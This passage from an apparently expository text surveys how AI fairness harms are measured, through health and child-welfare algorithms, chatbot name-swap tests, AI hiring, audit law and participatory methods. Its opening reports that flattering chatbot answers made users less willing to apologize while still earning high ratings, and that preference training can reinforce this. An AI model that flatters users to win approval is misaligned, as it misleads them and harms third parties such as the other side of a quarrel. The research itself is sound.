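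The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. In the conversations about real conflicts, the researchers instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They didn't include a balanced model or a group without a model, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They also chose ambiguous conflicts for these conversations, so some participants may have been right, in which case being less willing to apologize wasn't a harm. The imagined disputes had a clearer standard for judging who was right, but both experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized.

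Even so, the results show that high ratings don't rule out harm. The person on the other side of a quarrel may never get an apology, and has no chance to rate the conversation. Ratings can also make the problem worse if developers use them in preference training, because the model learns to give the answers people like.

Low ratings can still be informative. In the voice assistant experiment, Black participants gave the error-prone version an average rating of 4.46, compared with 5.30 for the better one, so their satisfaction fell along with their self-esteem. White participants' ratings didn't change significantly. If one user in ten were Black and other users' ratings stayed the same, the overall average would fall by only 0.08 points. A company would have to compare ratings by group to notice the problem, and even that comparison could fail to reveal harm from flattering answers.

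## Observation of systems in use

In most of the experiments described so far, people used a system for a few minutes on a task that researchers had set. Other researchers study systems that hospitals, county agencies and employers already use, where a score can affect who gets extra medical care or whose family an investigator visits. Their evidence comes from records, interviews and sometimes random assignment. This evidence can reveal harms that tests of the model miss and show how staff and applicants respond to a system.

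### A health algorithm that predicted costs

Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helps choose patients for these programs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

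The algorithm doesn't use race. It uses a year of insurance claims to predict how much a patient's care will cost in the next year, and health systems treat that prediction as a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues checked the scores with a form of calibration:

E[*Y* | *R* = *r*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R* = *r*, white]

Here E means the average, *R* is the risk score and *Y* is an outcome. The condition requires Black and white patients with the same score to have the same average outcome. It roughly held for cost: in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were in worse health than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Measures of blood pressure, diabetes and kidney failure showed the same pattern.

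The two results differ because care for Black patients costs $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors' biases. Suppose care for a white patient with four conditions costs $10,000 a year and care for a Black patient with the same conditions costs $8,200. An algorithm that predicts both costs correctly will rank the white patient higher. More accurate predictions would not change this, because the difference in cost is real. An engineer who tested the algorithm only against actual costs would have found it accurate for both races. This is measurement bias, and the researchers could detect it only because they also had medical records.

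To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally healthy. The Black share of the patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance. The researchers also trained three new algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. This comparison gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each algorithm scored highest.

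| What the algorithm predicts | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The share was still well below 46.5%, so that headline figure is too high an estimate of what changing the label alone would achieve.

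Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.83). Picking the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised it to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772. The researchers then suggested a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because this test used past data, it doesn't show how many more Black patients later joined a program or whether their health improved. It also relies on the health systems' assumption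 that the sickest patients benefit most.

### Child-welfare workers and a risk score

Staff can also depart from a tool's scores often enough to change whom the tool affects. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the workers who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The original version predicted whether a child would enter foster care or be the subject of another report within two years.

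Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. That policy would have investigated 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers' gap was 9 points. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis*, repeated the comparison:

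| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

An engineer with only the scores would have expected a gap more than twice as wide as the real one. However, the workers' gap was almost the same before the tool arrived, so they "reduced" the disparity only in the sense that they did not adopt the tool's larger one. The hypothetical policy would also have investigated more of these children, about 59% compared with about 47% for the workers. In the original data, though, the workers' gap was smaller whichever cutoff the researchers chose.

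To learn why, the researchers watched and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors. Many thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families. In one case, the tool gave the maximum score of 20 to a family with a long record of using public mental-health services. The caseworker wanted to close the report because the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing. Some workers deliberately took account of racial bias in who gets reported. Others were not trying to reduce the gap, and one supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". These conversations took place in 2021, when workers were using a newer version of the tool, so they may not fully explain decisions from 2016 to 2018.

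The corrected data also reversed the comparison between the tool and the workers. In the original analysis, the tool alone was accurate for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the new analysis, the tool was accurate for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and the researchers no longer think they can tell which is more accurate. Accuracy is hard to judge partly because a decision affects the outcome used to judge it. A child whose family nobody investigates is probably less likely to enter foster care, so the records can't show what would have happened after an investigation.

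A software fault also gave some families the wrong score until December 2017. Cheng and colleagues used the corrected scores, so some apparent disagreements involve scores the workers never saw. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) made use of the fault and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They also found that workers' willingness to follow the tool did not differ by race in a way that would have compounded past injustice.

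### Did the tool change the racial gap?

A county deciding whether to buy such a tool needs to know how decisions with it compare with decisions without it. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call Cheng and colleagues' comparison "purely theoretical" because nobody designed the tool to work alone. They instead compared Allegheny County's decisions before and after its introduction:

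effect on the gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

Stapleton and colleagues' corrected figures give a change in the gap of (50.2 − 50.5) − (43.1 − 42.7) = −0.7 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues, who used data from 2010 to 2020 and counted reports rather than individual children, found a larger reduction of 3.3 points from an initial gap of 11. The gap in how often children were removed from home within three months also narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

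Most of the reduction occurred among the highest-risk reports, for which the tool recommends an investigation by default and a supervisor who disagrees must override it. This suggests a different explanation from that of Cheng and colleagues, who credit workers' judgment. If Rittenhouse and colleagues are right, the county reduced the gap partly by limiting that judgment. Both explanations could be true, since workers might correct the tool's mistakes in some cases while the default prevents theirs in others.

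Workers could narrow the gap by overlooking children in danger, so Rittenhouse and colleagues counted the closed reports in which a child entered foster care within six months. The rate fell from 3.0% to 2.7% for reports involving Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% for those involving white children. These figures are encouraging, but foster care is an imperfect measure of danger because it also depends on officials' decisions.

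The before-and-after comparison assumes that, without the tool, investigation rates for Black and white children would have moved in parallel. The rates had followed similar trends before 2016, which supports the assumption but can't prove it. Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county.

Random assignment avoids this assumption. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied child-protection workers who had access to a risk score for a randomly chosen subset of families. Access narrowed the racial gap in investigations among children with low scores. But only 4% of the children in that agency's cases were Black, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, compared with over half of the reports in Allegheny County. The result may not hold for a different population or a tool with a stronger default.

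### Replaying ChatGPT requests with different names

A chatbot's users rarely get a score or a formal decision, so researchers need another way to tell whether it treats them differently. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, describe the method behind the OpenAI test mentioned earlier. It has five steps:

1. The researchers collect real requests. They used 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT subscribers and sorted them into tasks such as writing a story or a cover letter. They kept only the first message of each conversation, because a user's later messages depend on the chatbot's replies.
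2. They send each request to the model again with different names attached, such as "My name is Ashley" and then a typical man's name.
3. A language model, GPT-4o, reads both replies without knowing which name produced which. It judges whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. It then repeats the judgment with the replies in the opposite order.
4. The researchers subtract the share of pairs that reverse the stereotype from the share that fit it.
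5. People and the model both judge a separate set of pairs, so that the researchers can check whether they agree. The prompts for these pairs come from public collections of chats, which keeps the subscribers' requests private.

The subtraction removes differences that arise by chance. A user might ask for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get the education projects and the man the engineering ones, and in another 25% the reverse will happen, so the net rate is zero. If women get education projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the shares are 36% and 16%, for a net rate of 20%.

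Across randomly chosen requests, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%, or one pair in 1,000, but it varied by task. For story requests, the rate for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was above 2%, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates were about 3 to 12 times as high before the last stage of training, which suggests that this stage removes much of the bias. The quality of replies did not differ significantly by gender or race.

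The human check supported the gender results much more strongly than the race results. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's average ratings was 0.86 for gender, where 1 is perfect agreement. For comparisons with white names, it was 0.75 for Asian names, 0.67 for Black names and 0.34 for Hispanic names. When the researchers told the model which reply went to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, so they had to hide that information.

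This method can find differences that no single user could notice, because each user sees only one reply. But it holds the wording of the request fixed. If women tend to phrase a question differently and get worse answers as a result, the test will miss the difference. Chatbots also don't always know a user's name, and ChatGPT had access to it in about 15% of chats at the time. The test can't show what happened to users afterwards, such as whether a student chose a different career because of a chatbot's suggestion.

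OpenAI made the method part of its internal testing and was still using it for GPT-5.6. Outsiders can apply it to public prompts, but they can't repeat the original study because its conversations are private.

### AI job interviews

An employer can observe outcomes directly by randomly assigning applicants to different procedures. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with a recruitment firm and about 70,000 applicants. Some applicants spoke to a human interviewer, some to an AI voice agent, and others could choose. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), all the jobs were entry-level customer-service positions in the Philippines. In all three groups, human recruiters made the hiring decisions, based on the interview and a standardized test.

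The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reports that AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number of people still employed after 30 days by 17%. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 applicants got an offer after a human interview, 112 would get one after an AI interview. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

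Applicants also answered a survey about their experience. Jabarian told Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, that reported gender discrimination was half as high among people interviewed by the AI. Because the firm assigned interviewers at random, differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain this. But applicants can miss discrimination or report it where there was none, and if few reported it under human interviewers, the absolute change can be small. To find out whether women were treated more equally, a researcher would need to compare men's and women's job offers under each kind of interview.

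eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI's interviews and that applicants found the AI interviewer less natural. An average improvement could hide a loss for people whose speech the system misunderstands, such as the woman who had to record her answers twice.

Another field experiment shows that applicants may drop out before a fair assessment can help them. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 3,296 applicants for US technology jobs to different interview formats. In a recorded interview, applicants answer questions on a website without an interviewer. Only about 40% of applicants continued when they had to record an interview, compared with about 85% when there was no interview. Some of the best-qualified applicants dropped out, and women were 5.1 percentage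 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. Fewer applicants dropped out when the online interview was live, but that group had only 94 people.

Both a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then scored the completed interviews. The AI gave women and underrepresented racial minorities higher scores than the recruiters did, and its shortlists included over 10 percentage points more women. However, dropout records show that the recorded interviews also deterred women before anyone could score them. A test of the AI's scores alone would miss this and make automated hiring appear to benefit women. An employer could avoid the deterrent effect by using the AI to assess live interviews, though the experiment does not show whether applicants would accept that.

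The AI's scores also predicted applicants' careers a year later at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. This is evidence that the AI wasn't simply favoring women at the expense of quality. Still, later employment depends on other employers' decisions, which may also be biased.

### People's own reports of unfair treatment

Company records can show that an applicant dropped out but not why. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people interested in the same jobs, Avery and colleagues found two likely reasons. When an employer used recorded interviews, people expected more competition and thought the process was less fair.

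Surveys can also show how people change their behavior before a system judges them. Eloundou and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by the recruitment-software company Greenhouse in which 19% of job applicants had changed their names because of concerns about discrimination. In another survey they cite, Muslim participants assumed their name was one of the most important factors in how a language model might judge them unfairly. The Greenhouse figure concerns discrimination in general, so it doesn't measure harm from AI, but it shows a problem for audits that infer ethnicity from names. An applicant who adopts a typical white name to avoid discrimination will count as white in the results, so the audit may miss the group most worried about bias.

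### New York City's audit law

In most places, researchers need a company's permission to observe its hiring system. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to publish a summary of bias audit results for automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test the tool before the employer first uses it and again every year. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

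The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each category of people:

impact ratio = selection rate of the category / selection rate of the most selected category

This calculation gave 0.70 for women in the hiring example. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample.

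The auditor must do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of them. The combinations can reveal differences that cancel out when sex and race are compared separately. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups apply, and the tool selects 20 white men, 12 Black men, 12 white women and 20 Black women. The selection rate is 16% for men, women, Black applicants and white applicants alike. But Black men and white women each have a ratio of only 0.6, because their 12% selection rate is divided by the highest group's 20%.

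Using the median can also hide a disparity among the highest scorers. If a tool scores 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women above the median, the women's ratio is 0.92. But if recruiters interview only the 200 highest scorers, and these are 140 men and 60 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

Missing data can have the same effect, because applicants don't always state their sex or race. Suppose 400 of the hiring company's 1,000 female applicants leave the question blank, and only 20 of them get an interview. The other 600 women get 120 interviews, a rate of 20%, which is the same as the men's. If all the men answer, the audit will find a ratio of 1, although the true ratio is 0.70. Auditors must report how many people they couldn't classify, so readers will know that data is missing but not how it would change the ratio. Auditors may also leave out categories that make up less than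 2% of the data, and they don't have to test for bias by age or disability.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so it relies on publicity and on existing discrimination law to change employers' behavior. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested how much publicity the law had produced. They had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

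The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not use automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools don't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. An outsider can't distinguish these cases from a violation, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". An employer with a poor result might also stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published ratios probably don't represent hiring tools in general.

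City officials also had trouble finding violations. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the city agency responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

A city that waits for complaints will miss people who don't know that a system judged them. Job applicants at least know that someone rejected them, but the patients whom the health algorithm ranked too low had not applied for extra care, so they never received a rejection they could question.

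## Studies that combine technical and user evidence

Some researchers collect both measurements of a system and reports from the people it affects, because each can be used to correct errors in the other. These researchers have asked people to report problems, choose a standard, predict harms or try a system out, but tests in real use remain scarce.

### Twitter's image cropping

In 2018, Twitter began cropping photos for previews with a model it had trained on records of where people look in a picture. The model gave each part of a photo a saliency score, an estimate of how strongly that part attracts attention, and the software centered the crop on the point with the highest score.

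In September 2020, Twitter users posted photos that showed a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person and complained that Twitter's image crop kept the lighter-skinned one. Others complained that it chose men over women, or a woman's body over her face. One user pointed out that a few striking photos can't establish a pattern, and another ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photos. Twitter explained in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its own earlier tests, with 200 trials for each pair of groups, had shown no racial or gender bias.

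Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, turned the complaints into research questions. They worked at Twitter and had access to the model. They joined photos of two people from different groups and recorded which person the model chose. If it treated the groups equally, it would choose each about half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the differences from that 50%:

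| Comparison | Difference from equal treatment | Group favored |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 8% | Women |
| Black and white people | 4% | White people |
| Black and white women | 7% | White women |
| Black and white men | 2% | White men |

If these are percentage points, the model chose the woman in about 58 of every 100 mixed pairs. The users were right about race but wrong about the direction of the gender bias. A company that acted on their complaints without measuring the bias might have widened the gender gap.

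The researchers also checked 100 photos of men and 100 of women for crops that focused on bodies. About three crops per 100 missed the head, and these centered on things like the number on a sports jersey. Twitter concluded that there was no evidence of a systematic problem. However, even when a sample of 100 photos contains no crops focused on bodies, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, which would affect many pictures on a large site. The users' examples could therefore have been real but not typical.

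Part of the racial disparity may come from the rule that only the highest score counts. If the model scores the white person 0.51 and the Black person 0.50 in every photo, the crop centers on the white person every time. Yee and colleagues call this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for the option with the highest value, and warn that it can amplify small differences in other machine-learning systems too.

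No metric covered the complaint that people couldn't choose how their own photos appeared. Even if the model had selected every group equally often, people still wouldn't have had that choice. Yee and colleagues recommended replacing saliency-based cropping with a design that gives users more control. In March 2021, Twitter began testing a version of its phone apps that showed standard-shaped photos in full. It later launched this for everyone, with a preview of how a photo would look once posted.

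It is hard to tell how much the measurements influenced this decision, because Twitter had already promised in 2020 to give users more control. The complaints alone might have led to it. Cropping was also an unusually easy case because anyone could see the results and rerun the test with new photos, and Twitter could largely do without the model. A hospital with 100 places in a care program has to choose among patients, so it can't leave the decision to them.

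### Choosing a metric with the people affected

When an institution does need a model, the people it affects can help decide what counts as fair. Most surveys of perceived fairness collect each person's opinion separately. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, designed a process in which people also have to reach an agreement. It has four steps:

1. Explain: each person explores the model and the fairness metrics with an interactive tool.
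2. Ask: the person ranks their three preferred metrics, says how large a gap is acceptable, and gives reasons.
3. Review: a group goes over the definitions together.
4. Negotiate: the group compares its members' preferences and settles on a metric.

The explanations matter because people can pick out the worst-off group on a dashboard such as FairAware without understanding its metrics. The EARN tool covers eight metrics, including most of the common ones. It also includes conditional statistical parity, which requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in some legitimate respect.

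In the hiring example, suppose 500 of the 1,000 men and 200 of the 1,000 women have five years' experience, and the company interviews 30% of experienced applicants and 10% of the others, regardless of sex. It then interviews 150 + 50 = 200 men and 60 + 80 = 140 women, the same numbers as before. The system fails demographic parity but satisfies conditional statistical parity if experience is a legitimate reason to prefer someone. The data can't show whether it is, so this metric needs discussion. An applicant might object, for example, that the company itself gave women fewer chances to gain experience.

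Luo and colleagues tried the process with 18 people who had no AI background and considered a credit-rating model from the point of view of the people it rates. The researchers concluded that the process helped participants express and negotiate their preferences. But no participant took the lender's point of view, so the experiment didn't test whether borrowers and lenders could agree.

Earlier research suggests that such agreement would be difficult. Luo and colleagues cite a study of lending in which data scientists preferred to compare groups, while lending experts focused mainly on individuals. People in the same role can disagree too. In 2021, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used an interface and interviews to ask people about fairness in a tool that predicts child maltreatment. Some preferred equalized odds and others demographic parity.

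*Negotiating AI fairness* (Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas, 2025) describes a simpler method used in an EU research project. Computer scientists chose the possible measures and then worked with social scientists to describe them without mathematics. People then ranked the measures by how important it was for each to be equal across groups. For lending, they prioritized equal true positive rates, which amounts to Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity. For identity checks, they ranked equal true positive rates, true negative rates and overall accuracy above equal selection rates.

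Demographic parity was not the favorite in either case, although it matched most participants' choices in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments on crime and cancer prediction. The difference may be due to the system's purpose or the study's method. In one study people ranked written descriptions, while in the other a program inferred their preferences from examples. A company that used only one of these methods could easily mistake an effect of how people were asked for a public consensus.

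Both EARN and the ranking exercise also start from a list of metrics that experts wrote. Someone who thinks a bank shouldn't automate loan decisions at all can rank the metrics, but the ranking won't show that objection.

### Letting the public write a model's principles

A chatbot has too many uses for one fairness metric to cover, but the public can help choose the principles that guide its training. In constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a language model uses a written list of principles to revise its own answers and to choose the better of two answers. Further training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely.

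Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to contribute to a list of principles for how an AI system should behave. Participants voted on statements and could add their own. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements that had broad support across groups with different opinions, and rewrote them as principles. They then trained one model on the public's list and another on a list written by Anthropic.

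Huang, Siddarth and colleagues reported in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) that the model trained on the public's principles had lower bias scores than the comparison model in all nine social categories of BBQ, a benchmark of questions about stereotypes. The two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness.

The comparison can't show which principles reduced the bias, because the researchers changed the whole list at once. The public's list emphasized objectivity and impartiality more, which may also have suited BBQ, because the benchmark rewards neutral answers to its ambiguous questions. The participants didn't test whether the finished model treated them better in ordinary use.

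Requiring broad support prevents a majority from outvoting everyone else, but it can also exclude a principle that matters a great deal to a small group and divides the rest.

### Linking biases to expected harms

Neither Suresh and Guttag's list of causes nor Shelby and colleagues' list of harms shows which causes lead to which harms. In *ECHO* (2025, revised 2026), Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali tried to connect causes to harms by asking people what they would expect.

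One study examined five biases from the AI life cycle: representation, measurement, algorithmic, evaluation and deployment bias. Algorithmic bias here means a fault in the model's design, such as excessive simplicity. The researchers used ChatGPT-4 to help write two short scenarios for each bias, one about disease diagnosis and one about hiring. They combined each scenario with four points of view. For hiring, these were an applicant, marginalized groups of applicants, a developer and the company.

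The participants were 251 students at two European universities, most of them in computer science and other technical fields. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two scenarios and chose up to two likely harms per scenario from Shelby and colleagues' categories. ChatGPT-4 also answered every question, and the researchers combined its answers with the students'. The table shows the harms respondents chose most often for diagnosis and the share who chose each.

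| Bias | Harm to the patient | Harm to marginalized patient groups |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Worse health or well-being (60%) | Stereotyping (67%) |
| Measurement | Worse health or well-being (63%) | Stereotyping (79%) |
| Algorithmic | Worse health or well-being (80%) | Stereotyping (67%) |
| Evaluation | Worse health or well-being (56%), lost opportunity (56%) | Alienation (44%) |
| Deployment | Worse health or well-being (47%) | Stereotyping (42%) |

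In hiring, 72% of respondents expected evaluation bias to make an applicant lose opportunities, and 58% expected representation bias to do so. For algorithmic bias, the most common answer was loss of a service or benefit (47%).

The kind of decision seems to have influenced these answers more than the kind of bias. Respondents expected all five biases to harm patients' health, and their most common concern for job applicants was lost opportunities. Tantalaki and colleagues therefore also looked for harms that respondents chose unusually often for a particular bias. Two of the strongest links were from evaluation bias to alienation among marginalized patients and to "reifying categories" (treating social categories as fixed and natural) in hiring.

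The statistical evidence for most of these links is weak. The expected harms clearly differed between biases in only one of the eight combinations of field and viewpoint, the one for marginalized patient groups (p = 0.001). Four others passed a looser test (p < 0.10). Within these five, the researchers flagged 23 of the 205 possible pairs of bias and harm as links, but about ten would pass their threshold by chance. Each scenario averaged only about 16 responses, so a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

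Each bias had only one scenario in each field, so some links may reflect details of that scenario. For example, the scenario for algorithmic bias in diagnosis described a model that treated age as a fixed sign of a risky pregnancy. Respondents often chose "reifying categories" for it, but they might not have done so for a different fault in a model's design. Some respondents also chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence.

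These are expected harms, and the researchers state that their study doesn't establish causes. Expectations are still useful before a system exists, when there are no outcomes to measure. If the hiring company plans to test its model only on recent graduates, the 72% result is a reason to count how many interviews older applicants later lose. Evidence of actual harm has to come from records like those Obermeyer and colleagues used.

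### Testing one system in three ways

NIST tested AI applications with both experts and ordinary users in a pilot of ARIA, its program for assessing AI's risks and impacts. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organizations submitted seven applications. Each performed at least one of three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals and planning travel.

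*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three applications that NIST tested in three ways. In model testing, NIST sent each application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, 51 people tried to make the applications break their rules. In field testing, 19 people used them for ordinary purposes, such as finding a recipe that suited their diet. Experts judged the conversations from all three tests, and the red teamers and field testers also answered questionnaires about their experience.

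The pilot measured validity and reliability, meaning whether an application worked as intended and did so consistently. It didn't measure bias, but its scoring method shows what can happen when researchers combine technical tests and user opinions into one number.

NIST converted all the answers to a risk scale from 0 to 10, on which higher is worse. In effect, a rating of 6 out of 7 for helpfulness became a risk of 1.67, and a middling rating of 4 became 5.00. The scores then formed a tree, with individual answers at the bottom and a single risk score at the top. NIST (2025) gives these scores for two of the applications:

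| Test and judge | Meal planner | TV application |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing, experts | 6.30 | 2.29 |
| Red teaming, experts | 3.74 | 3.75 |
| Red teaming, testers | 3.05 | 3.34 |
| Field testing, experts | 3.56 | 3.58 |
| Field testing, testers | 2.03 | 5.00 |
| Overall risk | 6.30 | 4.29 |

For the meal planner, the calculation is:

model testing = (9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5 = 6.30

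red teaming = (3.74 + 3.05) / 2 = 3.39

field testing = (3.56 + 2.03) / 2 = 2.80

overall risk = the highest of 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80 = 6.30

The five numbers in the first line are the experts' scores on separate questions, such as whether the application worked and how good its answers were. The field testers' scores are medians, so 2.03 is the middle of their five item scores (1.67, 1.67, 2.03, 3.33 and 3.59).

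Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the meal planner did so badly in model testing and so well with users. Users may have missed problems that experts noticed, the application may have struggled with automated prompts, or the prompts may have been unlike ordinary use. In the detailed scores, when the experts judged the field testers' conversations on the same five questions, the average score was only 2.84, so most of the gap came from the conversations rather than from who judged them. All eight fixed prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for a July 4th meal, and one asked for them "the more raw, the better".

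For the TV application, the difference came mainly from the judges and the questions they answered. The experts scored the field conversations at 2.88 on those five questions, not far above the 2.29 they gave in model testing. The testers gave middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, each of which converted to a risk score of 5.00. But the typical tester strongly disagreed that the application had revealed spoilers, which converted to a risk score of 0.0. An application that revealed very little about a series could produce this pattern. A developer who saw only the 5.00 might look for a failure to block spoilers, when the testers' complaint was that the application told them too little.

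Averaging would hide these disagreements. The mean of the three test scores is 4.16 for the meal planner and 3.38 for the TV application, and neither figure shows whether the experts or the users found more problems. Taking the worst score, as NIST did, preserves a serious warning but ignores all the other evidence. If every field tester had found the meal planner perfect, its overall risk would still be 6.30. The worst score can also come from the least reliable test. Greenberg and colleagues note that the meal planner's high scores in model testing came from small samples.

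The choice between a mean and a median can change the result. Using a mean would lower the TV testers' score from 5.00 to 3.33 and the overall risk from 4.29 to 3.55. The highest score would then come from red teaming instead of field testing. The two applications also performed different tasks, so NIST warns against comparing their scores to decide which is better.

Researchers who used the same method to study bias would need to be especially careful with medians. Suppose 15 of 19 testers rate a speech-recognition system 6 out of 7, and the other four, who all speak the same dialect, rate it 1. The median is still 6, so the risk score is 1.67, the same as if all 19 had rated it 6. The mean risk would be 3.42, which would show that there was a problem but not which group it affected. Separate scores for each group would identify the affected group, though four people are too few for a reliable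 estimate.

### Different ideas of fairness

Combining the evidence is harder when the people involved mean different things by fairness. Gibin and colleagues interviewed 29 experts, mostly sociologists and computer scientists. They also collected 171 complete survey responses from members of groups at risk of discrimination, such as migrants and women at risk of social exclusion. Finally, they held six workshops with 59 participants in total.

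Computer scientists and lay people both wanted less discrimination, but they had different priorities. The computer scientists wanted systems to keep working in unexpected conditions, which lay people often overlooked. Lay people wanted decisions to allow for personal circumstances, which the computer scientists didn't mention as a requirement. One expert had seen a similar conflict in workshops on lending, where lenders wanted AI to be systematic and customers wanted it to be compassionate.

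People can use the same word without noticing that they mean different things by it. For example, a computer scientist may consider a loan decision explained once a program has approximated how the model reached it, but a rejected borrower wants to know what information the bank used and what to do next. Similarly, computer scientists often use "bias" to mean an imbalance in data, while sociologists are more concerned with the inequalities that produced it. Some experts also argued that an unbiased system can be unfair because of its purpose, and gave facial recognition as an example.

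Gibin and colleagues argue that better communication isn't enough, because computer scientists have more influence than other researchers, and experts have more influence than lay people. They want to change these power relations so that all sides can negotiate on more equal terms. Their own project shows why this might matter, since lay people ranked the metrics only after computer scientists had decided which ones to offer.

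The evidence of disagreement is stronger than the evidence that shifting power would make systems fairer. The survey wasn't representative, and Gibin and colleagues acknowledge that their concern about power influenced their methods and analysis. They also didn't compare projects with different distributions of power to see which produced fairer systems. A shift in power wouldn't remove the mathematical conflicts between metrics, though it could let borrowers instead of the bank decide which metric to give up.

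### Pressure on developers and token participation

Developers who want to listen to users may not have the time or authority to do so. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), nine AI practitioners described organizations that put speed and efficiency ahead of ethical reflection. They had to justify work on fairness against deadlines, budgets and performance targets, and good intentions often faded as projects went on. Several wanted common standards or outside oversight, which they saw as a safeguard rather than an obstacle.

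Nine interviews are too few to show how common these pressures are, but Balayn and colleagues also found that employers' incentives affected how practitioners used fairness toolkits. A company that gives its engineers a better way to collect complaints but no time to act on them is unlikely to improve its system much.

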